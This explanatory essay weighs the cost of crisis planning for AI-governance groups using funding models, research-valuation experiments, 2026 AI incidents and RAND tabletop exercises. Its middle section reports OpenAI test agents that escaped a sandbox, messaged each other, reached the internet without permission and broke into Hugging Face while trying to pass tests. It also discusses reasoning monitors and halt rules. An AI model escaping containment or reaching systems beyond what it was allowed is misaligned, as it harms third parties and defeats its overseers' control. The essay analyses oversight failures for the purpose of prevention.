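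Cotton-Barratt also noted that if AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who prepares for it will probably look foolish afterwards, because the danger will seem never to have been real. Whoever writes the runbook in the worked example faces the same problem, since there is a 92.5% chance that it never helps in a crisis. A manager who judges planning by whether the last plan was useful will nearly always conclude that it was a waste, even if it was a good bet.

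*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes a larger model, in which a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again.

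With their guesses for the inputs, the best plan is usually to spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year over the 2020s. They put actual spending at no more than 3%. The best rate is highest, at about 35%, if AGI is likely by 2030 and safety is hard.

They assume that doubling a year's spending on research multiplies that year's progress by only 1.23, and that the factor for spending on influence is 1.15. On these assumptions, returns to research diminish so steeply that the first 20% of the money produces about 60% of the progress. Cook supplied the estimates and says he spent at least five minutes on each one, "sometimes no more". His range for research runs from returns that almost vanish after the first dollars to returns that diminish fairly gently.

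The part of Cook and Corlouer's model closest to crisis planning is the "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive. The outcome is 36% better than with no alarm if the funder can then spend 10% of the remaining money over six months, and 56% better if the funder can spend 20% over a year. They conclude that it is important to recognise when AGI is close and to have a plan for the period that follows.

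The 36% comes from comparing a funder who has an alarm with one who doesn't, and the funder with the alarm responds well without spending any time on preparation, so not all of the gain can be credited to the plan. Measuring the plan's value would require comparing a funder who has a plan when the alarm sounds with one who has the alarm but no plan. Cook and Corlouer assume that only a tenth of the money could be used in time, partly because people may doubt the alarm and partly because large payments are slow. A plan that settles in advance who can approve emergency grants might let the funder use more.

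They also expect last-minute research money to achieve very little, because only a few people inside an AI company may have the access they need. In their model, though, doubling the stock of research before the alarm makes research during it about 1.23 times as productive. That supports counting the governance researcher's paper as crisis preparation.

In a second version of Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder builds up things that grow, such as skills and trust, and then uses them for work that loses its value quickly. They call this "crunching". If AGI is likely around 2030, the funder should use 5% to 10% of these resources each year. If it is likely around 2040 or 2050, the funder should use at most about 3%. A runbook resembles this short-lived work, so the result is a reason to write one only when the crisis may be close.

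But the funder reaches the highest rate of crunching only after the year in which AGI is most likely to arrive. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is better as long as the field is growing faster than the chance of AGI is falling. One reader of the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether to reject the model. It is at least a reason not to use the model as a timetable, because an organisation that waits until after the most likely year has a good chance of being too late.

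*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) used the same model to estimate the value of better forecasts. A funder who switched from being nearly certain that AGI was some way off to being nearly certain that it was close could improve the outcome by 40% by changing the spending schedule. For the opposite switch, the improvement was 20%. These percentages depend on the same quick guesses, but they support spending some time estimating p before spending hundreds of hours on a plan.

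A more recent argument complicates the case for concentrating on early AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that, assuming no AI takeover in either case, the future would be 30% to 50% better if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if it does by the end of 2027. One reason is that a few people are less likely to seize power in a slower transition. If the estimate is right, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later case would have to reduce it by up to 1.5 points in the earlier one to do as much good.

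Forethought, a research organisation, calls the note rough but thinks that experienced people who can start work immediately may do the most good by focusing on the earlier case. It also says that detailed plans for using techniques that are ready now look most valuable if time is short. For the researcher, this suggests that G depends on timing as well as p. G might differ between a crisis in 2027 and one in 2035, even if the same runbook fitted both.

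Two papers from October 2026 consider how to divide time and computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a test for the value of a month's pause, which weighs the safety gained against the danger people face while they wait. It treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and allows that a later pause may achieve more than an earlier one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) adds the question of how much of the most advanced computing power should go to safety. Such work could eventually help people estimate how many ordinary hours a crisis hour is worth. This is one of the numbers the researcher most needs, and her choice between 10 and 50 is still a guess.

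### Measuring direct work

The formula uses an hour of ordinary direct work as its unit, but there is no agreed way to measure what such an hour achieves. The objection planners sometimes hear, that they can't prove their plans would help, usually applies equally to alignment or policy work, because it is just as hard to prove that this work has lowered the risk of a catastrophe.

One small experiment shows how much the estimates vary. Nuño Sempere, of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, asked six researchers in effective altruism how many times more valuable one piece of research was than another. The 15 pieces ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) reports that the six ranked the items in a fairly similar order but disagreed enormously about the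 differences in value. One person's answers implied that the best item was about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst, while another's implied about four trillion times.

Their own answers were also inconsistent. One researcher valued one item at 33 times another when he compared them directly, but at 400 times when he compared them through the items in between. A second researcher, who had tried hard to be consistent, gave answers that implied a ratio of 10 for one pair by one route and 50,000 by another. The participants spent only an hour or two on the task, and some weren't sure what "value" meant, so more careful estimates might vary less.

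Later that year, Sempere asked six researchers to value the larger AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018 (*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, 2022). Each researcher valued every grant with two methods, giving a 90% confidence range each time. In many cases, a researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, the group mostly agreed. Sempere considers this agreement a weak sign of accuracy, since people may converge because they learn from each other or because they feel pressure to.

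In a larger survey, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, 50 people with experience in AI alignment compared various goods with one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme such as MATS. The median value for that researcher was equal to $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker, but individual answers varied widely. The group also valued a five-point improvement in American AI policy about as much as 13 technical academics. One commenter found that extremely implausible, given the power of the US government, and others replied that the improvement was too poorly defined to value.

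This problem can go unnoticed in a model that assumes an answer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which analyses a race to build AGI, assumes that more time for safety research always raises the chance of a good outcome, with diminishing returns. The chance rises from near zero with no research time to near certainty with unlimited time. This assumption is reasonable for studying a race, but it can't be used to work out what another hour of research is worth.

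The researcher's comparison is easier than these because she knows both her paper and her runbook better than a grantmaker would. She can also describe step by step how each might do good, as Sempere recommends for important decisions. For the paper, she might estimate the chance that a committee reads it, the chance that it changes the bill, and how much the change would help. This makes her guesses easier to criticise, but not reliable. When Sempere tried it for GovAI, his estimate of how much GovAI reduced existential risk rose about sixfold after he replaced single numbers with ranges and revised one of them.

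Since the unit is so uncertain, small differences in net value mean very little. In the table of the three views, the planners' +550 would fall to −850 if each of the 350 hours of planning displaced work worth five ordinary hours instead of one. She should trust the result only if it still holds when she changes her more doubtful inputs by that much. The result for a one-day checklist often will, because even if its eight hours are worth 40 ordinary ones, it doesn't have to achieve much to be worth more than that.

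### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

If benefits are measured in lives, including human extinction in G can make the formula favour planning. Suppose the future could contain ten million billion people, and the runbook has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving them all. Its expected benefit is ten million lives, or more than 28,000 for each of the 350 hours. By that reasoning the organisation should plan all day, but the same reasoning would justify anything else with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction.

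The same argument applies to direct work. If the researcher's paper also has a one-in-a-billion chance, it has the same expected benefit, and the huge number of lives cancels out of the comparison. The answer then depends on which of the two chances is larger. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so the calculation doesn't help her.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people often exaggerate the benefit as well. He says they consider risk over all of time when their work would reduce it only for a period, ignore the other risks humanity would still face, and neglect how populations change. The first two mistakes matter for a runbook. A runbook that lasts two years can help only with crises in those two years. And if humanity would still face a 1% chance of extinction every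 year from other causes, surviving this crisis would give it about 100 more years on average, rather than millions.

The researcher can avoid most of this by expressing G as an improvement in what her team gets done, as in the worked example, and by setting an upper limit on it before she calculates. Suppose she decides that no runbook could more than double the value of her team's crisis work. If that work is worth 10,000 ordinary hours, G can't exceed 10,000, and the 350 hours are worthwhile only if the chance that the runbook helps is at least 3.5%. With a 30% chance of the crisis, u has to be at least 12%. She can estimate u by considering how likely her colleagues are to open the runbook during the crisis and how likely it is to fit what they find.

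## Whether prepared plans were used in the AI incidents of 2026

In the researcher's formula, u is the chance that a plan fits the crisis and that people use it. She could do little more than guess at it until 2026, when AI companies that already had written plans ran into serious trouble. OpenAI had a response plan when its own AI agents broke into another company, and a list of danger thresholds when a new model seemed to reach one of them. Anthropic had promised to pause development in some circumstances, but withdrew the promise. Some people told davekasten that planning based on his memo had helped them.

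### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The tests ran in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. Agents running on two of the models escaped the sandbox and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. Nobody had told them to do this. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July.

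Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. Staff linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in on 20 July and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July.

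OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, repaired it, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

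Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives much the same account. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead. A critical post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects to this discrepancy. By writing "should", OpenAI concedes that the staff's decision was unreasonable given what they knew, which "could" leaves open.

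### Would a runbook have helped?

Before the break-in, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The plan includes procedures for deciding whether an event counts as a safety incident, judging how serious it is, and notifying the right teams. OpenAI also had a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents.

The work of 5 and 6 July looks like a competent response to an ordinary security problem. Staff closed the hole, removed the exposed credentials and warned the supplier. But the agents were still trying to pass very hard tests, and they soon found another way out. The people leading the response didn't know that agents had been using the service to communicate, although another team had seen them doing so in May. OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.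 In the formula's terms, people probably followed a plan made for a different kind of problem.

A better plan might have made the biggest difference on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The monitoring tool had worked and staff had found the source of the activity, but they had no rule to stop the test unless they could show the activity was harmless. Someone could write that rule in an hour, though getting research teams to accept it would take longer.

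The rule is easier to recommend in hindsight, because on-call staff also see false alarms. Suppose each unnecessary stop takes up 100 staff hours and one alert in 50 is serious. OpenAI would spend about 4,900 hours on false alarms for each serious incident it caught. That may still be worthwhile, since experts told Fortune that the computing power alone for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. But a small organisation with the same rule might soon start ignoring it.

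OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That system is technical safety work, and planning could not have replaced it. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. An alert also achieves little if the person who receives it decides to let the test run, as happened in June.

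Hugging Face had a different gap in its preparations. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked them because the requests contained real attack material. The staff hadn't expected this. They switched to an open model on their own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before an incident. This runbook item takes little time to prepare and fits many kinds of attack.

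Nearly everything public about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided comes from OpenAI. Outside investigators looked at other questions. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and a third researcher spent a total of six days at the company studying how the agents behaved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to interview staff and rerun the models involved. Interviews would be especially useful for learning whether anyone opened the response plan in June and what they thought it required.

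### The rules written afterwards

OpenAI's changes since July give a fairly clear picture of what its plan had lacked.

| Problem | OpenAI's remedy | What the remedy mostly takes |
|---|---|---|
| The team that saw the signs in May and the leaders who responded in July had different information | Severity levels that determine which behaviour staff must report, and to which teams | Writing and agreement |
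| On-call staff let the test continue on 27 June | For the most severe alerts, staff pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Writing, agreement and practice |
| Testing resumed on 7 July before anyone understood what the agents had done | Named people who decide when to stop work and when to restart it | Writing and agreement |
| Staff took days to find and stop every copy of the models | Tools that can halt a whole class of tests across the company | Engineering |

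The governance researcher could put remedies like the first three in the first ten hours of her own runbook. These three specify who must be told about a problem, what happens by default, and who decides. None depends on predicting what the next incident will look like.

Stopping every copy of a model is harder. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the break-in, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. An instruction in a plan to stop every copy wouldn't have helped staff find it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

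Weekend timing may also have mattered, though there is no evidence that weekend staffing caused OpenAI's mistakes. 27 June was a Saturday, and 5 and 19 July were Sundays. The intruders also moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A runbook that names only one decision-maker is weak if that person can't be reached on weekends.

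These remedies are evidence of what was missing, but they don't yet show what works. OpenAI wrote them for an incident it already understood, and the next one may be different. They won't really be tested until an on-call engineer has to stop an expensive training run because of an alert that nobody can explain.

### OpenAI's pause

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the newest models it intended to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. She also reported that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to pause once a model became a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that it had found that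 an unreleased model called Astra posed such a risk.

A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. The dates suggest that something other than Astra's rating caused the pause. If the rating had caused it, the pause would have been a striking success for an if-then commitment.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as already done. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI reached that conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the Hugging Face incident. It also contains the first firm Critical rating for Astra, on 1 September, four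 days after OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run.

So the break-in probably started the two-week pause. The framework may also have played a part, since staff could have expected Astra's results, and OpenAI gives both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. The company's statements leave the cause unclear. In August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which is hard to reconcile with the order of events.

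The framework more likely influenced OpenAI's decision on 7 August to pause any work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also cited the framework's threshold by name and acted before it was certain that Astra had crossed that threshold. This is good evidence that staff used the document.

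OpenAI didn't follow its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to the letter, though. Under the framework, the company would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August, work on Astra that met the new requirements continued. OpenAI could answer that it had now specified the controls, so the halt no longer applied. That leaves the company a lot of discretion, since it can end a halt by writing its own standard, and its leaders make the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, argued that the document wasn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards didn't state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

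The plan was also out of date. In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise it again before any model reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the text dated from 2023 and that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, when Astra might already have crossed that threshold.

OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Several senior people responsible for safety had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would leave if there were no pause. *OpenAI tightens controls*, a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes growing efforts in Congress to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had a strong commercial reason to release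 Astra quickly. The pressure might have been enough to slow OpenAI down without any framework, but the company would then have had to agree on a definition of "too dangerous" in the middle of a scandal.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) includes a similar case among its two hypothetical scenarios. Staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months, and the company stops developing it until safeguards are ready. The actual warning came from a few days of tests, so OpenAI had much less time, but it had guessed the type of crisis nearly three years early. This counts against the argument that there are too many possible crises to plan for, at least for a company that can anticipate what its own models will be able to do.

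The 2023 version also called for safety drills at least once a year, so that staff could build "muscle memory" for emergencies. In 2025 OpenAI made drills a lower priority and turned to continuous testing of its safeguards. Nobody can say whether a drill would have changed the decision of 27 June, but staff could have practised deciding whether to stop a suspicious test.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

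In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development. Rohin Shah prefers the weaker wording, and openly withdrawing a promise is better than breaking it in a crisis.

But outsiders who relied on the promise lost its protection before any crisis tested it. People who spent years persuading companies to adopt such commitments have to count this one as a plan that was not in place when the incidents happened.

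The contrast with OpenAI in August was awkward for Anthropic, which had usually been more cautious in public. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic said that it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It told Axios that its commitment to safe AI development hadn't changed. Anthropic may have been right about the safeguards, and outsiders could still dispute its reasoning, but they could no longer hold it to its earlier promise to stop.

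A company can slow down without a binding promise, either by choice or under government order. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports that both companies said they had put the brakes on development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards. If so, Anthropic slowed down without a binding commitment. The same article reports that in June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline, one of which later returned in a limited form. That order didn't depend on Anthropic's promises, which gives the researcher a reason to spend some of her hours on government powers, since a company can't remove them by editing its own policy.

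### What people told davekasten

davekasten wrote his checklist memo for an event in early 2026 and published it after the July incident. The note at the top that reports the praise doesn't name the people who gave it or describe what they did. They may have had a finished runbook with tasks and contacts, or they may have spent one useful afternoon discussing who would talk to journalists.

This is the only one of the four cases that involves the kind of organisation the researcher works for, but the evidence is thin. People who found the planning useless had less reason to write to davekasten, and those who found it helpful couldn't know how they would have managed without it. He also has an interest in the memo's success, although he reports the praise briefly and claims little from it.

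Such praise is weak evidence that the planning often helps. Suppose 30 groups did some planning based on the memo. If each had a 10% chance of finding the planning very helpful, there would be an 82% chance that at least two of them did. If each had a 40% chance, at least two almost certainly would. Hearing praise from two groups is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the planning often helps as it is if the planning rarely does.

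Better evidence wouldn't take much work to produce. A group could publish the plan it had on 15 July, mark which items it used in the following two weeks, and list what it had to improvise. The researcher would learn more from even five such accounts, including some from groups whose plans failed, than from many people saying that planning helped.

It is also unclear whether the incident should have triggered her own runbook, which she wrote for the day a leading lab announces that it has lost control of a model. OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July came close to that. Its agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company, but OpenAI had found them and was shutting them down, and no customer data was affected. Some of her colleagues would have wanted to call Senate staff that afternoon, while others would have wanted to save their credibility for something worse. OpenAI itself called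 the incident a "warning shot" in late August, but her team would have lost five weeks if it had waited for somebody to say so.

### How far four cases can narrow the estimate of u

On a generous count, in two of the four cases people used a plan that fitted: the restrictions on Astra and the planning that davekasten heard about. A stricter count would leave out the second for lack of detail. If the researcher starts with no opinion about u, two successes in four give her a 90% range of about 19% to 81%, and one success gives about 8% to 66%. The second range includes both the 10% that the supporters of direct work assumed and the planners' 40%, so the cases can't settle their disagreement.

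Even these ranges are too narrow, because the method treats the four cases as independent. Two of them happened at one company within a few weeks, and a third concerns the response to the same break-in. News coverage also distorts the sample. A test that an engineer stops in time by following a rule may go unreported, though companies are quick to publicise their own caution. Large AI companies also have on-call staff, legal duties and control over the models, so we may not learn much from their record about a group of ten people who hope to influence Congress.

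The cases are more useful for finding where plans fail. For a plan to work, somebody has to notice the problem and tell a person who can act, and that person has to accept the downsides of acting. The plan must also still exist and fit the problem. At OpenAI, people noticed in May and June, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests did so in response to the warning. Anthropic's promise was gone before the summer.

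Suppose the researcher estimates a 50% chance that her colleagues recognise the crisis, a 50% chance that the decision quickly reaches someone with authority, and an 80% chance that this person acts and the plan fits. Then u is 20%. If she writes down which events count, who decides, and who takes over when that person is away, she might raise the second figure to 90%, and u to 36%. With a 30% chance of the crisis and a G of 5,000 hours, that gain is worth 240 ordinary hours. Her team might need ten hours to agree on the rules, and few other additions to the runbook would be worth as much.

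## What scenarios and exercises yield for the hours they take

Better rules make the researcher's colleagues more likely to open the runbook, but that helps only if they then do better than they would by improvising. This gain is G in her formula. Real crises are too rare to measure G, so the nearest substitute is to watch people work through an imaginary crisis. Several groups have now run enough of these exercises to compare the hours spent with the results.

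### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND, an American policy research institute, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the president's senior national security advisers, with no preparation. A facilitator leads them through a crisis in two turns, and notetakers record which questions the players get stuck on and what they wish they had.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents have spread through the world's networks and begun taking over factories.

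The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. A government could hardly do both at once, so the players asked for faster ways to trace an attack and looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also asked for a way to shut down selected machines rather than all of them, backups for critical infrastructure, a private channel to Beijing and a detailed response plan.

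The four groups had 50 players in total and took 100 participant hours. Seventeen players were current or former government officials, including everyone in the fourth group. Nine of the 12 players in the third group were junior analysts. Officials' time is scarcer, but their play shows more about how a real meeting might go.

RAND's staff also had to design the scenario, run it and write it up. If the design and the report took 500 hours and each run took another 15 hours of staff time, the four runs took 660 hours including the players' time, or 165 per run. A fifth run with 12 or 13 players would add only about 40.

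That fifth run would probably add few new findings, because players in all four runs had already asked who was to blame, whether more attacks would follow and how to shut machines down selectively. The extra runs were more useful for finding rarer points. Only one group pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the phones and networks they needed to coordinate their response. If one group in four notices this, the chance of it coming up is 25% with one run and 68% with four. The governance researcher can prepare for losing those phones and networks in minutes by printing her contact list.

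Much of the rest was already known. Investigators have struggled to trace cyberattacks for decades, and an analyst can list missing capabilities without running an exercise, as Stix and colleagues did for *The Loss of Control Playbook*. The exercise added a clear picture of how one unanswered question could paralyse a government. The exercise was also realistic, since Hugging Face faced the same question about a real break-in nine months after RAND published the report.

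The series' exercise on biological threats, Viral Uplift, was larger. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. If each run lasted the series' usual two hours, participants spent 238 hours in total. Adding staff time, based on the same guesses, brings the total to about 890 hours.

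Participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which public health experts wanted long before AI became a concern. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, had also already run an exercise on AI-enabled biological misuse for senior people from government and industry at the Munich Security Conference (NTI, 2025). The Viral Uplift result is therefore more support for an old priority than a discovery. A half-hour survey of the same 119 people would have taken about 60 hours in total and might have produced the same ranking, though people may answer more thoughtfully after two hours in a simulated crisis.

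The short format does take little time. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) describes a two-day workshop with 22 people. If they worked eight hours a day, they spent 352 hours in total, about 1.5 times the combined total for all the Viral Uplift players.

A two-hour exercise may expose a disagreement without settling it. In a third scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has built AGI first. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. An official who learns this in an exercise at least knows which argument to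 expect in a real meeting.

In its full report on Robot Insurgency and its summary of Viral Uplift, RAND doesn't name any law, budget or government plan that changed because of the exercises. The main benefit may be practice for officials who could one day sit in such a meeting, which leaves no public record.

The exercises also take many hours in total. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours by autumn 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs. Even 200 runs of the same average size would take about 5,400 player hours, or three years of one person's working time. Gifts from Open Philanthropy and other donors helped pay for the series, so some of the money could have gone to direct work instead.

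Players' requests are also weak evidence about G. People who have just spent two hours in a crisis without a plan will say they want one, and asking takes no effort. The exercises show what players lacked but don't measure how much it would have helped.

### Scenarios that take a year

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that writes forecasts about AI, spends far more time on each product. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024 to write the sequel to an earlier forecast that had held up well. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is a detailed story of how superintelligence might arrive within a few years, and it ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

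Four people wrote the story, drawing on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. If all four worked full-time for the roughly nine months before publication in April 2025, they spent about 5,400 hours. Two hundred exercise players at four hours each would add 800, bringing the total to about 6,000.

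AI 2027 reached far more people than any tabletop exercise could. The AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the site in the first few weeks and 166,000 views of one interview, and its members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say in their introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo that millions have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Divided among a million visitors, the work that went into it comes to about 22 seconds each, compared with the two hours that each RAND player spent at the table.

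These figures measure attention, and a visitor may leave after one paragraph. Vance read it, which is good evidence that a long scenario can reach someone with power, but not that it changed any of his decisions. Some readers may have changed careers or started taking the risk seriously, but such effects are hard to trace, as they are for a policy paper.

The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, each can check that the other is complying, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project says the scenario took most of its time for a year. Staff at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, also worked on it for months. The AI Futures Project may write another scenario, but it hesitates because "these megaprojects take so much time".

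If five people at the project spent 70% of a year on it and three people at Lightcone spent four months each, the total would be about 8,100 hours. That is enough for 23 runbooks if each takes the researcher's organisation 350 hours. Some people have proposed a dedicated scenario team, which would spend a similar amount of time every year.

The main benefit of so much detail is that readers can say exactly where they think the plan fails. One reader objected that controls on large data centres might not be enough, because researchers could still publish a method that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, and wanted limits on sharing such research. Someone replied that those limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and another reader asked what would stop both governments from secretly using the method themselves. But the first critic admitted to having only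 skimmed the scenario, as is common with long documents. Reading it carefully also takes time. If 1,000 people spent five hours each on it, the total would be 5,000 hours, more than half of what it took to write.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. The value of writing the plan down depends on how much the document raises that chance, which their estimate doesn't measure. An increase from 10% to 10.1% could easily justify 8,100 hours, but nobody can detect so small a change.

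Some of those hours also count as direct work. In the interview, Kokotajlo recommends chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and devices that let countries check what happens inside each other's data centres. The governance researcher could start on any of these next week, and the work could be useful even if the two countries never reach a deal.

Long scenarios also go out of date. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, while in *AI 2040* it would have come in 2030 without the agreement. The team never presented 2027 as certain, but someone who had built a detailed runbook around the first scenario's dates would have had to revise it within about 15 months.

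### Rehearsing for a public revolt

The AI companies' private exercises for a public revolt are harder to judge because the companies haven't published them. According to Curi, the imagined disaster cuts people off from banking, the internet or even power and water. It might begin when a swarm of AI agents escapes from a test, or when someone finds a harmful use for a model that is already available.

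The planners assume that Democrats, whom they expected to gain power in the November midterms, would move quickly to shut AI down but run into three obstacles. Congress might lack the expertise, a slowdown in building data centres could damage a fragile economy, and nobody can take back the many open models people have already downloaded.

Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, treats the exercises as preparation for a revolt against the companies' own products. Critics had already questioned the companies' motives. In June, The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought their talk of slowing down sounded like marketing ahead of selling shares to the public. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to sideline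 competitors. Neither was talking about the exercises. A selfish motive wouldn't make an exercise useless, because a company that fears a shutdown has a strong reason to prevent the disaster that would cause one.

What the staff practise is more informative than the company's motive. If they rehearse finding and stopping their own agents and warning banks and power companies, the public benefits. If they rehearse defending the company on television, mostly the company benefits. Briefing Congress can help the public or the company. A member who understands that nobody can recall an open model is less likely to respond to a crisis with a law that can't work. But the planners' three obstacles are also arguments against restricting the companies.

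Since the planning focuses mainly on Congress and the laws that would follow a disaster, the exercises seem to serve the companies at least as much as safety. But outsiders may be seeing only the political part of OpenAI's exercises. The companies could address this suspicion by publishing a list of the laws they would support after a disaster, especially any that would restrict their own work. Some in the industry already support a bill that would require a kill switch for advanced AI, although experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system.

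| Exercise or scenario | Rough total hours | Product | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four runs | 660 | Lists of open questions, missing capabilities and missing plans | Practice for 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials |
| Viral Uplift, ten runs | 890 | Similar lists, with biological early warning as the top priority | Practice for 119 players |
| *AI 2027* | 6,000 | A detailed story of how AI might go wrong | Almost a million visitors within weeks, and a vice president among its readers |
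| *AI 2040: Plan A* | 8,100 | A detailed proposal for a US–China deal | Public debate about specific parts of the plan |
| AI companies' exercises | Unknown | Unpublished | Efforts to educate Congress |

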